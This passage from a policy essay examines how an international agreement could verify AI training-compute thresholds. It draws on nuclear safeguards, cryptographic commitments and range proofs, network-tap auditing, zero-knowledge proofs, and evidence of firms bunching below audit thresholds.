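The IAEA is the obvious comparison because it already inspects civil nuclear material worldwide. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA reported more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 locations in 2024. That is roughly two per location, far more than the 0.1 per site that four visits among 40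 sites would provide.

### The case for flags

Flags are much better suited to an auditor who already has a lead. If A declares that it had no run above 10^25 FLOP and someone produces the records of a run of 3 × 10^25, A has broken the agreement and can't blame the difference on utilisation. The verifier needs no information about A's other runs, its serving or its other sites. A large remainder is much weaker evidence, because if the verifier assumes 60% utilisation and finds 2 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained, A can truthfully reply that its chips never ran at 60%.

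Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could respond to an ambiguous finding like this by asking for clarification, then investigating the site more closely, then demanding more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could ask the party to switch off some of its clusters during the investigation. This sounds sensible for an occasional anomaly, but a balance whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold would generate anomalies every quarter, and the parties might get tired of them.

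Employees could provide evidence against a false flag, since large AI projects involve hundreds of them. The papers describing GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, by Baker and colleagues' count. Most employees couldn't say whether a quarterly total of 2.62 × 10^25 FLOP was right, but an engineer who had worked on a huge run would know that a report of "none" was false. Baker and colleagues propose that a party regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the verifier, for visits of equal length, so that nobody can tell who reported something. They are unsure how well this would work against a government that used only a small, loyal group, and they expect AI to reduce the number of people such projects need.

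States can also use their own intelligence services, from which the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations. A party with a strong service may therefore be content with flags, while a party with a weaker one would have to trust another state's intelligence and might prefer figures it can check itself.

An auditor could also use chip logs to check a threshold attestation, since Shavit's fingerprints can be used without adding up a country's total compute. The developer still has to keep detailed training records, but it can hand over sealed versions and reveal the contents only as needed.

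A verifier with a lead needs the right to follow it up. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include challenge inspections, which one party can demand at a site it suspects. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements and concluded that strong regimes should prioritize how much inspectors can see and whether inspections follow automatically or the inspected state can delay or refuse them. Their scoring gives extra weight to both features, so the rankings can't prove that these matter most. But a challenge inspection seems of little use if the challenged state can delay it until it has removed the evidence.

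Wan and colleagues expect that reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events would be easier to apply to frontier AI than deep access to models and training data. Flags backed by challenge inspections fit that description fairly well. But if A hides a run and nobody discloses it, A's "none" will look like everyone else's and give the verifier no reason to challenge it.

### Nuclear material accounting

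Nuclear inspectors have long used a calculation like the compute balance. They call the remainder "material unaccounted for", or MUF, and the U.S. Department of Energy gives it as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. A plant that started with 100 kg of material, received 40 kg, shipped 30 kg and finished with 109 kg would have a MUF of 1 kg.

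If a plant handles separate items that inspectors can count, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other value is a sign of a problem. If the plant processes material in bulk, inspectors expect some MUF, because every measurement has some error and processing isn't perfectly tidy. They compare the MUF with the combined uncertainty of all the entries used to calculate it.

A compute agreement has to cover both chips and operations. Chips have serial numbers, so a count should match the register exactly. Operations are more like the bulk material in a nuclear plant, but they are harder to audit in one respect, because a finished calculation leaves nothing for inspectors to weigh. Without reliable logs, the verifier has to estimate both what the chips could do and what they did.

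Suppose that A's capacity at 40% utilisation and its four declared amounts each have a standard error of 10%, and that the errors are independent. The remainder is then 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, with a standard error of 3.4 × 10^24. Zero is well within the range of ordinary error, so A may have hidden nothing. If the errors are normally distributed, there is also about a 5% chance that the true remainder is above the line. Nuclear auditors face the same difficulty. A plant that handled 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could lose track of 50 kg, which is enough for several bombs.

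Even a perfect balance covers only what a state has declared. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that *all* nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For another 92 states with comprehensive agreements, it concluded this only for *declared* material. To reach the broader conclusion, it also has to look for undeclared material and activities, and that work was still under way for many of the 92. Similarly, a verifier that balanced every declared chip in A could draw a conclusion only about the declared chips.

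### The small quantities protocol

The IAEA also tried requiring very little of states below a threshold, but later changed this policy. In 1974 it adopted a standard "small quantities protocol" for states with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) describes the protocol as suspending most of the detailed procedures while a state qualified. A qualifying state could hold up to 1 kg of plutonium, or larger amounts of uranium, but none of it in a nuclear facility such as a reactor. According to the Arms Control Association, the state didn't have to disclose its inventory.

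This saved a lot of paperwork for countries that had almost nothing to inspect. It also left the agency without figures to check whether a state was still below the limits, and without the right to inspect there. By 2005 the protocol was in force in 76 states. That June the agency's board agreed that the protocol was a weakness in the system, according to the IAEA, and on 20 September it decided to change the standard text.

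The revised protocol still suspends many of the procedures, but a state must submit an initial report on all its nuclear material and accept inspections. It must also notify the agency before it exceeds the limits and as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. A state that already has or plans a facility no longer qualifies. States can combine their later reports into one a year.

Existing protocols didn't change automatically, so the IAEA had to persuade each state to amend its own. Nearly twenty years later, 15 states still had the original version. The IAEA says that version significantly limits its ability to reach a credible conclusion about such states, and it drew no conclusion for any of the 15 in 2024. It reports that Cyprus, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had amended their protocols by mid-2025.

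This is good evidence against letting parties below a line report nothing. It is weaker evidence against flags, because the original protocol removed inspections along with the reports and didn't require a state to keep declaring that it was below the limits. The board was also responding to a weakness in the rules, and its decision doesn't show that any of the 76 states had abused them. Its modest solution required a small state to give figures once, so that inspectors could compare them with what they found, but not to keep the full accounts of a country with reactors. A compute agreement could treat a state with a few hundred chips similarly. It would be harder to excuse Country A, with 10,000 chips and a run at 92% of the line, from keeping full accounts.

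## Proving that an amount is below the line without revealing it

An auditor learns a lot about a party's posture from exact figures but can check very little if it receives only flags. Country A could avoid part of this dilemma by proving that its largest run was below 10^25 FLOP without revealing that the run took 9.2 × 10^24. Nuclear scientists faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to confirm that a container held more than a certain amount of plutonium without learning how much.

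### A plutonium test with two lights

The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 so that international inspectors could verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. The plutonium's exact properties were secret. Shea (2001) explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that neither state could declare them without violating its own laws and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three parties considered every measurement method they could identify and concluded that any of them could expose weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw readings.

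The parties to the Trilateral Initiative decided to compare each reading with an agreed, unclassified value and show inspectors only which was larger. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists three such tests: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is below 0.1, and whether the mass is above an agreed threshold. The mass test reports its result as a flag. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Trilateral Initiative*, this would have given inspectors far less information than they get from routine plutonium inspections, but the parties accepted it as sufficient.

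The instrument used standard radiation detectors inside an information barrier, a combination of shielding, electronics and procedures that keeps the readings from getting out. Its computers had no hard drives and held secret data only in memory that goes blank without power. If anyone opened the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cut the power.

The host state must be sure that such a device leaks nothing, and the inspectors must be sure that its result is correct. These needs conflict because the more inspectors see of the device's workings, the more secrets they might learn. Shea says that the host country would have to manufacture and certify every instrument used on its territory, so inspectors would depend on a machine built by the party they were checking. They would have to confirm for themselves that the device works properly, a step known as authentication,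 which Shea calls the IAEA's most challenging task.

The designers mainly addressed this by giving the instrument two modes. In open mode, inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. In secure mode, they saw only the results. The measuring computer received no signal indicating the mode, so it couldn't be programmed to give correct results in open mode and false ones in secure mode. But the unclassified samples might be quite unlike the secret ones. The secrecy also made repairs difficult. Langner and colleagues report that engineers spent a lot of time hunting for intermittent faults in two American prototypes because the faults appeared in secure mode, which gave no diagnostic information.

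The initiative ended after political relations changed, but the engineers carried on. In June 2009 a Russian weapons institute in Sarov showed American observers an instrument that compared plutonium mass with a threshold of 2 kg and reported the result with red and green lights. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how the observers, who weren't allowed in the room, watched videos of each morning's measurements in the afternoon. To check that the videos were genuine, the observers telephoned the operators and asked them to smile and wave at the camera. They also handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's video. Thron and colleagues conclude that measures like these can add confidence but generally can't provide certainty.

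A finished training run leaves nothing to measure, unlike plutonium in a container. But comparing the amount with the threshold is easier for compute, because cryptography can do it without a device that both sides have to trust.

### Sealing a number

The basic tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. A puts a number inside and hands the envelope to the verifier. The verifier can't read the number, and A can't change it. If A later has to open the envelope, the verifier can check that the number is the original. A sealed figure is an amount that a party has committed to in this way and will reveal only if a challenge requires it.

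Arms control researchers have proposed seals for other secrets. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (2017), Glaser and Philippe consider using them to confirm upper limits on warhead numbers. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes a procedure in which a state seals a declaration about its missile silos and must then show, under satellite observation, that the silos selected by a public random number generator are empty.

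A simple way to seal a number is to use a hash function, which turns any message into a short string of digits. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the message from the string, or to find two messages with the same string. But hashing the number 92 by itself would not hide it, because a rival could hash every whole number up to 1,000 and see which result matched. A would therefore add a long random number to the message before hashing it.

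Hashes can't be added together, which turns out to matter for the compute balance. Bünz, Bootle and colleagues (2018), in *Bulletproofs*, use a different kind of seal, the Pedersen commitment:

C = g^x × h^r

Here x is the secret amount and r is a random number that only A knows. The public values g and h belong to a mathematical group in which raising a number to a power is easy but finding the power from the result is infeasible. If A knew which power of g equals h, it could open the seal to show any amount. The parties can prevent this by deriving g and h from public digits such as those of π, so neither has to trust the other to choose them.

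The seal keeps x secret even from a rival with unlimited computing power, because every possible amount is consistent with C for some value of r. The guarantee that A can't change the amount is weaker, since it would fail if A learned to find the powers, for example with a large quantum computer. This suits a treaty, because A's secrets stay safe indefinitely, while the guarantee against changes needs to last only as long as someone might ask A to open the seal.

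### Proving that 92 is no more than 100

A now has to prove something about the sealed number without opening it. In units of 10^23 FLOP, A's largest run is 92 and the reporting line is 100. A seals 92 as C. The verifier can then calculate

D = g^100 ÷ C = g^8 × h^(−r)

which is a seal containing the difference, 8, although the verifier doesn't know that. If A can prove that D contains a number that isn't negative, the run was at or below the line.

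The group's arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so a negative number appears as a very large positive one. If the run had been 105, the difference would be −5, which a typical system would represent as a 78-digit number. A therefore has to prove that the difference has few digits. A range proof does this using the difference's binary digits.

The number 8 is 0001000 in seven binary digits. A seals each digit separately and proves that each seal contains either 0 or 1, without showing which. It is enough to prove that the sealed digit equals its own square, because only 0 and 1 do. The verifier then combines the seven seals with weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and checks that the result equals D. Seven digits can't express anything above 127, so D can't contain a larger number that stands for −5.

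A difference of up to 127 would also allow a run of −27, so A could invent a negative entry to cancel part of a real one when the verifier adds them up. A prevents this with a second proof that the 92 itself fits in seven binary digits. Cryptocurrency exchanges have the same problem when they prove their solvency, since an exchange could otherwise invent customers with negative balances to reduce what it appears to owe.

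A should also round its amounts up before sealing them, or a run of 100.4 would become 100 and pass. Smaller units require few extra binary digits. With 64 digits, A could count in units of ten million FLOP and still express a run of 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

Proving each binary digit separately makes the proof long. The systems that Bünz and colleagues set out to replace needed 3.8 kilobytes for a 64-digit number. Their method covers all the digits with one proof, whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of digits. Going from 8 digits to 64 increases it only from 482 to 675 bytes. The method can also combine 32 proofs of 64 digits each into 996 bytes. On one thread of a laptop processor, creating a single 64-digit proof took 29 milliseconds and checking it took 4.

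This is the most mature part of the scheme. The cryptocurrency Monero was already hiding payment amounts with seals and range proofs when Bünz and colleagues published their paper. But they acknowledge that an earlier version of the paper contained a critical vulnerability in its description of one step, so both sides would want their own experts to examine the software.

If the verifier sees only the range proofs, it learns what a flag would have shown. Proofs against several lines would narrow down the amount as repeated flags do, so the treaty has to specify which lines a party must prove its amounts against.

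### A balance of sealed figures

Multiplying two Pedersen seals gives a seal that contains the sum of their amounts. In a payment system, this lets anyone check that the money going into a transaction equals the money coming out, without seeing either amount. The same method restores the check on the compute balance, in which declared uses plus an unexplained remainder must equal what the chips could have done.

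At 40% utilisation, A's cluster could have delivered 308 units in the period. A seals its three training runs (92, 60 and 30), its serving (80) and the remainder (46). The verifier multiplies the five seals to get a combined seal. A then reveals the sum of its five random numbers, but not the individual numbers. The verifier uses this sum to confirm that the combined seal contains exactly 308.

A adds nine range proofs, which show that each training run and the remainder are between 0 and 100 and that the serving entry isn't negative. Bulletproofs requires the number of proofs to be a power of two, so A would pad them to 16, which takes 932 bytes with 64-bit numbers. The verifier could check these in about 33 milliseconds and would learn that A's return balances and that the remainder is too small to hide a run above the line, but not how large any entry is.

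The verifier can also keep its running total of remainders sealed. It combines the seals from successive periods and asks for proof that the total is below 100. A state with several AI companies could do something similar across sites. Bünz and colleagues describe how several parties can produce one joint range proof without showing each other their amounts.

This doesn't settle the argument about utilisation, and a verifier that could choose the rate could use it to narrow down A's total. A can pass at 47% but not at 48%, so a verifier that asked for both proofs would learn that A's declared total was between 261 and 269 units, which reveals almost as much as the exact figure. The parties should fix one utilisation rate before anyone seals anything.

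### True numbers and missing runs

A could seal 92 for a run that took 150. All the proofs would still work, because they concern only the number A sealed. A could also leave out a run and pad its serving entry to cover the gap.

Sealing still makes lying harder, because A has to decide what to claim before it knows what the verifier will find, and its entries have to be consistent with each other. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed two additions that would help. The verifier supplies a fresh random number for each declaration, so a party can't reuse an old declaration. The party also includes a hash of its previous declaration in each new one and signs the result, so it can't later disown or replace part of its history.

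But the parties need a way to connect the sealed number to what the chips did. Researchers have suggested several, which differ greatly in whom the parties would have to trust.

### Records signed by the chips

A chip could count its own operations and sign the count with a secret key stored inside it. A would then have to show that its sealed figures matched the signed counts from all 10,000 chips. This method would slow the chips very little. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), protected areas of a processor, which can attest to the software they run, are fast but require trusting the chip's vendor.

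That dependence is a serious obstacle between rivals. If A bought its chips from an American company, it might suspect the counting circuit was also spying. If A made its own, the verifier might suspect the chips would sign whatever A wanted. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, rejects this approach in his June 2026 proposal, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. He points out that researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by changing only the traces of other elements in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He adds that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have failed with anything beyond extremely simple chips.

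His argument is convincing for a treaty between the United States and China, but less so for a regulator and a company in the same country, who might both accept a vendor's word. New chips would also take years to reach data centres, and existing ones would remain in use.

### Taps on the network

Cankaya would monitor the network cables and leave the chips unmodified. Devices called network taps would copy the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world and send the verifier only hashes of it, while the operator kept the original data. Later, the verifier could pick some hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility at the operator's site. Computers there would check the data against the hashes and rerun the work to see whether the results were the same.

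Neither side has to trust the other's taps, because glass splitters give both sides a copy of everything that leaves a tap. The splitters contain no electronics and are easy to inspect. The operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) sets out a detailed design for such a device.

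Catching false records doesn't require many random checks. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks will find at least one of them with 96% probability. To hide a run of 10^25 FLOP among its declared uses, A would have to falsify about 38% of its declared computation. If each record represented the same amount of computation, ten checks would then catch A with 99% probability.

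However, the checks can only find false records of traffic that passed through a tap. Training is particularly hard to check because the chips exchange most of their data inside the cluster. The taps would have to surround the entire cluster or sample its very fast internal connections, and engineers are still testing whether that is feasible. The operator could also hide messages in ordinary traffic, so the design needs ways to remove or limit them.

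Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. He and his colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Banks, telephone companies and armed forces already use network taps, but nobody has tested the complete design.

He also doubts that checking a model's total training FLOP would be enough to prevent secret AI development. The agreement he has in mind would also control which models a state may run and what it may use them for, and counting operations could not verify compliance with those rules. His objection is weaker for a treaty that only limits the size of training runs, but such a treaty would still need evidence like his to show that the count was accurate.

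### A facility that answers pass or fail

The secure facility in Cankaya's design is a modern version of the plutonium instrument. A would bring its training records to the facility and open its sealed figure there. The facility would compare the two and report only whether they matched. The comparison could use evidence from the taps or records from another source, although records A had prepared itself would be much easier to fake.

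The plutonium instrument was a single machine built by the host. Cankaya would use at least three sets of computers: one trusted by A, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would all receive the same data, and nothing would leave unless their answers agreed. Each party could still do the heavy work of rerunning calculations on ordinary AI chips, which it might not fully trust. These chips would receive the inputs but not A's declared answer, so a compromised chip couldn't copy it.

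The facility needs only a small sample of A's records, so it might fit in three server racks. That would make it cheap compared with A's cluster and practical to guard closely. It also needs much better protection, because it would contain the verifier's programmable computers alongside A's models and data. Even a few leaked bits could matter, and the verifier's computers could leak a bit by deliberately producing a wrong answer. Cankaya therefore suggests that the parties agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they become suspicious.

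Many of the components are available now, but the parties would still have to build the facility and let experts attack it. Judging by the American plutonium prototypes, they should allow plenty of time for this and decide in advance who may see the error messages. They could also use A's calibration jobs to test the facility, much as the Russians measured plutonium samples of certified mass.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

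In principle, A could do without the facility and prove mathematically that its training used the declared number of operations. A zero-knowledge proof, of which the range proof is a simple example, convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Researchers have extended these proofs to the calculations inside AI models, which are far longer.

Producing the proof still takes too long to be practical for a large run. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A's largest run took 30 days on its whole cluster, so at that ratio the proof would take 82 years. It would probably take even longer, because the fine-tuning method they describe changes only a small add-on to the model, and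 A trained all its parameters.

Proving only a random sample of the steps would take much less computing. If the run had a million steps and the verifier asked for proofs of 100, the extra computing would be about 10% of the run. If 3% of the steps were not as A had declared, the verifier would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. A would first have to seal the state of the model at every step and show that the run started from random parameters. Otherwise A could start with a model it had already trained in secret and prove only the final part of the training.

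Some proofs require less computation but don't establish how much compute a developer used. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "proof of training" in which a developer seals a finished model, an auditor chooses test material, and the developer proves the model's score on it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main calculations took 131 seconds to prove. The proof doesn't examine the training, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model, and the proof can't show how much compute A used.

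Proofs of serving are improving faster. Xia and colleagues list one system that needed just under 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. They also list Attestable, a company that reports proving 53 tokens a second from a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. The results aren't directly comparable, but A might be able to prove its serving entry well before it could prove a training run.

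| Method | Whom the parties must trust | Cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip records | the chip's maker | small while running, but new chips would take years | commercial chips can vouch for their software, but rivals have no accepted way to trust them |
| Network taps with recomputation | each side its own devices, plus guards at the site | Cankaya's target is under 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% | parts in commercial use, full design untested |
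| Pass-or-fail facility | each side its own computers, plus guards at the site | perhaps three server racks | design only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | the mathematics and the software | about 1,000 times the work proved, in the fine-tuning that Xia and colleagues describe | research systems for small parts of training |

Cankaya would start with the facility and switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical, using the same hashes from the taps. Even a perfect proof of A's declared runs wouldn't show that A had no others. To rule out other runs, the verifier still needs the balance for declared chips and a way to look for undeclared ones.

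### Opening a sealed figure

A treaty also needs rules for when a party must open a seal. Opening one is simple, since A reveals the 92 and its random number and the verifier recalculates C. The difficulty is political, because a rival with an unlimited right to demand openings could learn every sealed figure.

The verifier should be able to demand random checks in the facility at any time and without evidence of wrongdoing, up to an agreed number, because it learns only whether A passed. Demanding that A reveal the figure to people is more serious. Any party to the treaty could make this demand, but only a few times a year, and it should have to present specific evidence to the treaty's technical body.

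The evidence for opening the seal should be hard to explain innocently. A rival's estimate based on an assumed utilisation rate would be a poor reason to open it. Readings showing a single training job occupying A's whole cluster for 59 days would be a much better one, because such a job would cross the line even at 20% utilisation. An employee's records of a larger run would also be enough, as would a sealed entry that failed a check in the facility.

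Cankaya distinguishes three ways a check can go wrong. If A can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed outright. If rerunning the work gives a different result, A may have lied or the equipment may be faulty. If the facility's computers disagree with each other, no result leaves the facility and the parties have to find out why. He doesn't say how they should investigate, which he considers partly a political question, but he wants a procedure that always traces the problem to either a technical error or deliberate cheating. The checks won't deter a party that can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if its rival treats every malfunction as cheating.

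The audience for an opened figure could grow in stages. A would first open it only inside the facility. If that didn't resolve the matter, A would show it to a few inspectors from the technical body, who would report whether the run had crossed the line. The rival government would see the figure only if the inspectors found a violation or couldn't reach a conclusion. A might still worry that the inspectors would leak the figure, but it would be revealing one amount rather than its whole return.

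A suspected site needs a different procedure, and Philippe and colleagues have designed one for North Korea. North Korea would seal a complete declaration of its nuclear sites before negotiations began, without giving the United States a list of targets. The scheme divides the map into 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart, and seals an entry for each. Nearly all the entries would record that nothing is there. A tree of hashes combines the entries into one short string, which the country would publish. The country could later open any entry without revealing the others.

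If the United States suspected a site, it would name the coordinates and North Korea would open the entry for them. If the declaration included the site, inspectors could visit it later. If it didn't, North Korea would have to accept a special inspection to show that nothing forbidden was going on there. A country that expects such challenges has a good reason to declare everything at the start.

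States could seal their registers of AI chips in the same way, which could matter to a government that is willing to declare its clusters but not to publish a map of them. The treaty would also have to say what happens if a party refuses to open an entry. If A refuses to open the entry for a run, the sensible rule is to treat that run as having crossed the line, since A could otherwise seal any number and never reveal it.

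## Activity arranged to stay just below the line

If Country A counted correctly and hid nothing, its flag of "none" is true, but a rival might still wonder why A's largest run stopped at 92% of the reporting line.

### Why parties stop short

A reporting line makes the burden of using more compute jump at one point. Suppose that crossing 10^25 FLOP brings inspections and a wait for approval. Going from 9.8 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP takes only some extra chip time and electricity, but going from 10.0 to 10.1 × 10^24 also brings the inspections and the wait. Economists call a jump like this a notch. A party that would otherwise go slightly past the line does better to stop at it, while one that wants to go far past it does better to accept the duties.

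The width of that "slightly" depends on the burden. The estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, gives a rough way to work it out. A developer that shrinks its run by a factor f has to wait ln f ÷ ln 3 years for better methods to make up the difference. If approval takes t years and the line is L, shrinking the run costs less time than waiting for approval whenever the ideal run was smaller than

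M = L × 3^t

With a line of 10^25 FLOP, a one-month wait gives A a reason to trim any run planned at up to 1.1 × 10^25. A three-month wait raises that to 1.3 × 10^25, and a six-month wait to 1.7 × 10^25. The formula counts only the delay, and many parties would mind inspectors reading their code far more. If crossing the line requires only an email to a regulator, hardly anyone has a reason to trim.

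A cap is the opposite extreme, because a larger run stays illegal however long a party waits. Every honest party that wants to exceed the cap has to stop below it, so a cluster of runs just under the cap may result from compliance alone.

### Restraint, sizing and structuring

A may never have wanted more than 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, because it had run out of money or good data, in which case the threshold didn't affect its decision. Or A may have planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and cut it to avoid the duties. That is lawful sizing, which might annoy the verifier but does reduce the compute A uses.

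Structuring is more serious. A would still do 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of work towards one model, but split it into parts that each stayed below the line. The term comes from American rules on cash, which make it an offence to break up deposits to keep them below the $10,000 reporting line. The offence depends on purpose, since someone might make several small deposits for ordinary reasons. A developer might also do several small training runs for ordinary reasons, and a verifier can't determine the purpose from a compute figure.

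Drafters need to cover work that a party divides among runs, stages, owners or reporting periods. A running total for each set of parameters covers most divisions by stage, and counting from the first day of a run covers divisions by period. Division among owners is harder. When several firms or countries share a run, every piece of it may be visible and declared, but the parties still have to agree whose total it belongs to. Daley distinguishes this from hiding a cluster, which is a problem of detection, and leaves open how the parties should add up a shared run.

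A party can also move work to an activity that doesn't count toward the threshold. Daley's example is the reasoning model, which can gain new abilities by computing for longer when it answers a question, without a new training run.

### Spanish firms and their tax inspectors

Evidence of how organisations behave near a threshold is much better in tax than in AI. In 1995 Spain set up a Large Taxpayers Unit to monitor firms with annual revenue above €6 million (originally a billion pesetas). Firms on both sides of the threshold are subject to the same taxes, record-keeping rules and automatic cross-checks, but above it there are more auditors per firm, and they are more experienced.

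Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, examined 285,570 firms that reported revenue of €3 to €9 million between 1995 and 2007. They found clear bunching, an excess of firms just below the line. Firms close enough to the line to have a reason to respond reduced their reported revenue by an average of about €94,000 (1.6%), including those that did nothing. The firms that did respond cut theirs by somewhere between €276,000 and €520,000 (4.6% to 8.7%).

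The same firms showed no sign of bunching at a different line, below which the corporate tax rate was five percentage points lower. Apparently they cared more about avoiding auditors than about getting the lower tax rate. If that carries over to compute, a line that triggers inspections will attract more avoidance than one that triggers a fee.

The firms near €6 million might have been turning away customers or hiding sales. To tell which, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez looked at what firms spent. If the firms just below the line had held back their output, they should have spent a smaller share of revenue on both materials and wages than the firms above it. They reported a smaller share for wages but a larger share for materials. This pattern fits firms that understated their revenue and wages and overstated their purchases, but it doesn't fit a real cut in output alone. Some firms may also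 have split into several legal entities, a practice the Spanish tax agency has documented.

An auditor of compute could use this test by comparing the power and chip-hours used per declared operation on the two sides of the line. If the runs just below 10^25 FLOP had used 15% more energy for their declared size than the runs further down, that would be suspicious, whereas their size alone would not be. Poor engineering could also explain the extra energy for any single run.

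Bunching also varied between industries. In sectors that sell mainly to other businesses, such as metal manufacturing, the average cut was €110,000 to €150,000. For retailers, restaurants and hotels it was only €60,000 to €70,000. Better auditors were less of a threat to restaurants because diners, unlike business customers, don't keep their receipts to claim tax back. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018), the published version of the study, again concludes that monitoring works best where transactions leave a paper trail.

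A government that thinks its security is at stake might go to much more trouble to stay below a threshold than a Spanish metalworking firm avoiding an audit. But the Spanish threshold changed only how closely the authorities looked, and that alone changed thousands of reports.

### Measuring an excess

To measure bunching, an analyst sorts the cases by size into narrow intervals and fits a smooth curve to the counts, ignoring the intervals around the line. The curve then shows how many cases each of the ignored intervals should have held. The excess is

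B = sum of (F − E) over the intervals just below the line

where F is the number of cases in an interval and E is the number expected from the curve. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez started the ignored stretch at €5.7 million. They extended its upper end until the cases missing above the line roughly matched the excess below it, which happened at €6.53 million.

Suppose that all the parties to a compute agreement together report 400 training runs between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the runs would spread evenly on a logarithmic scale if there were no line. Twenty intervals, each a tenth of a factor of ten wide, should then hold 20 runs each. The four nearest the line might look like this:

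| Size of run (FLOP) | Expected | Reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 to 7.9 × 10^24 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 7.9 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 20 | 32 | +12 |
| 10^25 to 1.26 × 10^25 | 20 | 8 | −12 |
| 1.26 to 1.58 × 10^25 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

B is 12. Chance alone would put 32 or more runs in that interval less than 1% of the time. Twelve runs would normally fill six tenths of an interval, and that width, measured up from the line, ends at 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. If all the parties reacted alike, those that wanted a run up to 15% over the line reduced it to stay under. By the earlier formula, they behaved as if they would lose about six weeks by crossing the line.

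With flags, the verifier couldn't have done any of this. If each flag covered a single run, the verifier would know that 212 runs were below the line and 188 above, when it might have expected 200 of each. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about a quarter of the time. Bins that each cover a factor of ten would give the same two totals. If the flags were like A's, which read only "none", the verifier wouldn't even know how many runs there were.

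Even with reported figures, a verifier may have too few runs to detect parties trimming them to stay below the line. Suppose there were only 12 runs between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP instead of 400. If nobody were trimming, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one run fell just below the line, and a 12% chance that at least two did. The verifier would need to find three there before the chance of that many landing there by accident fell below 5%. If the parties trimmed their runs exactly as in the table, it would find three or more only about 7% of the time. It would need around 380 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that trimming.

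Even a clear excess just below the line wouldn't prove avoidance, because people like round numbers such as 10^25. Uncertain measurement also makes the pattern less clear, because a cautious party will aim well below the line in case it has miscounted. In the Spanish study, a firm at 92% of the line, like A, would have been outside the range where the analysts looked for bunching.

With so few runs, a verifier could learn more by following one party over time. A's largest run had roughly doubled each period until it reached 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the next three were 9.5, 9.7 and 9.6 × 10^24, the doubling would have stopped just below the point where the duties start. A shortage of chips or data could have the same effect, but a chip shortage would be less plausible if the register of clusters showed that A's cluster had tripled in the meantime. A party that reports only flags still declares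 its clusters, so the verifier might notice that its chip count kept growing while it reported no runs above the line. The verifier couldn't tell whether the runs had stopped at 96% of the line or at 20%.

### The Claude models below 10^26

Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models might look like bunching, because California's threshold is 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to the Chinese technology press report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). A company that wanted to avoid both laws would keep its models below 10^26 operations.

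The disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic arranged its training to stay just below the line. The company didn't say how the models' totals were distributed, so readers can't tell whether they bunch there. backslashN quotes it as saying that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 operations. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, hasn't been trimmed to fit under 10^26. The totals also include post-training, so the company didn't get below the threshold by leaving out later stages of training.

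Training totals can also fall below the line without anyone aiming for that. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 2.5 × 10^26 operations one year would need about 8 × 10^25 the next, which is below the line.

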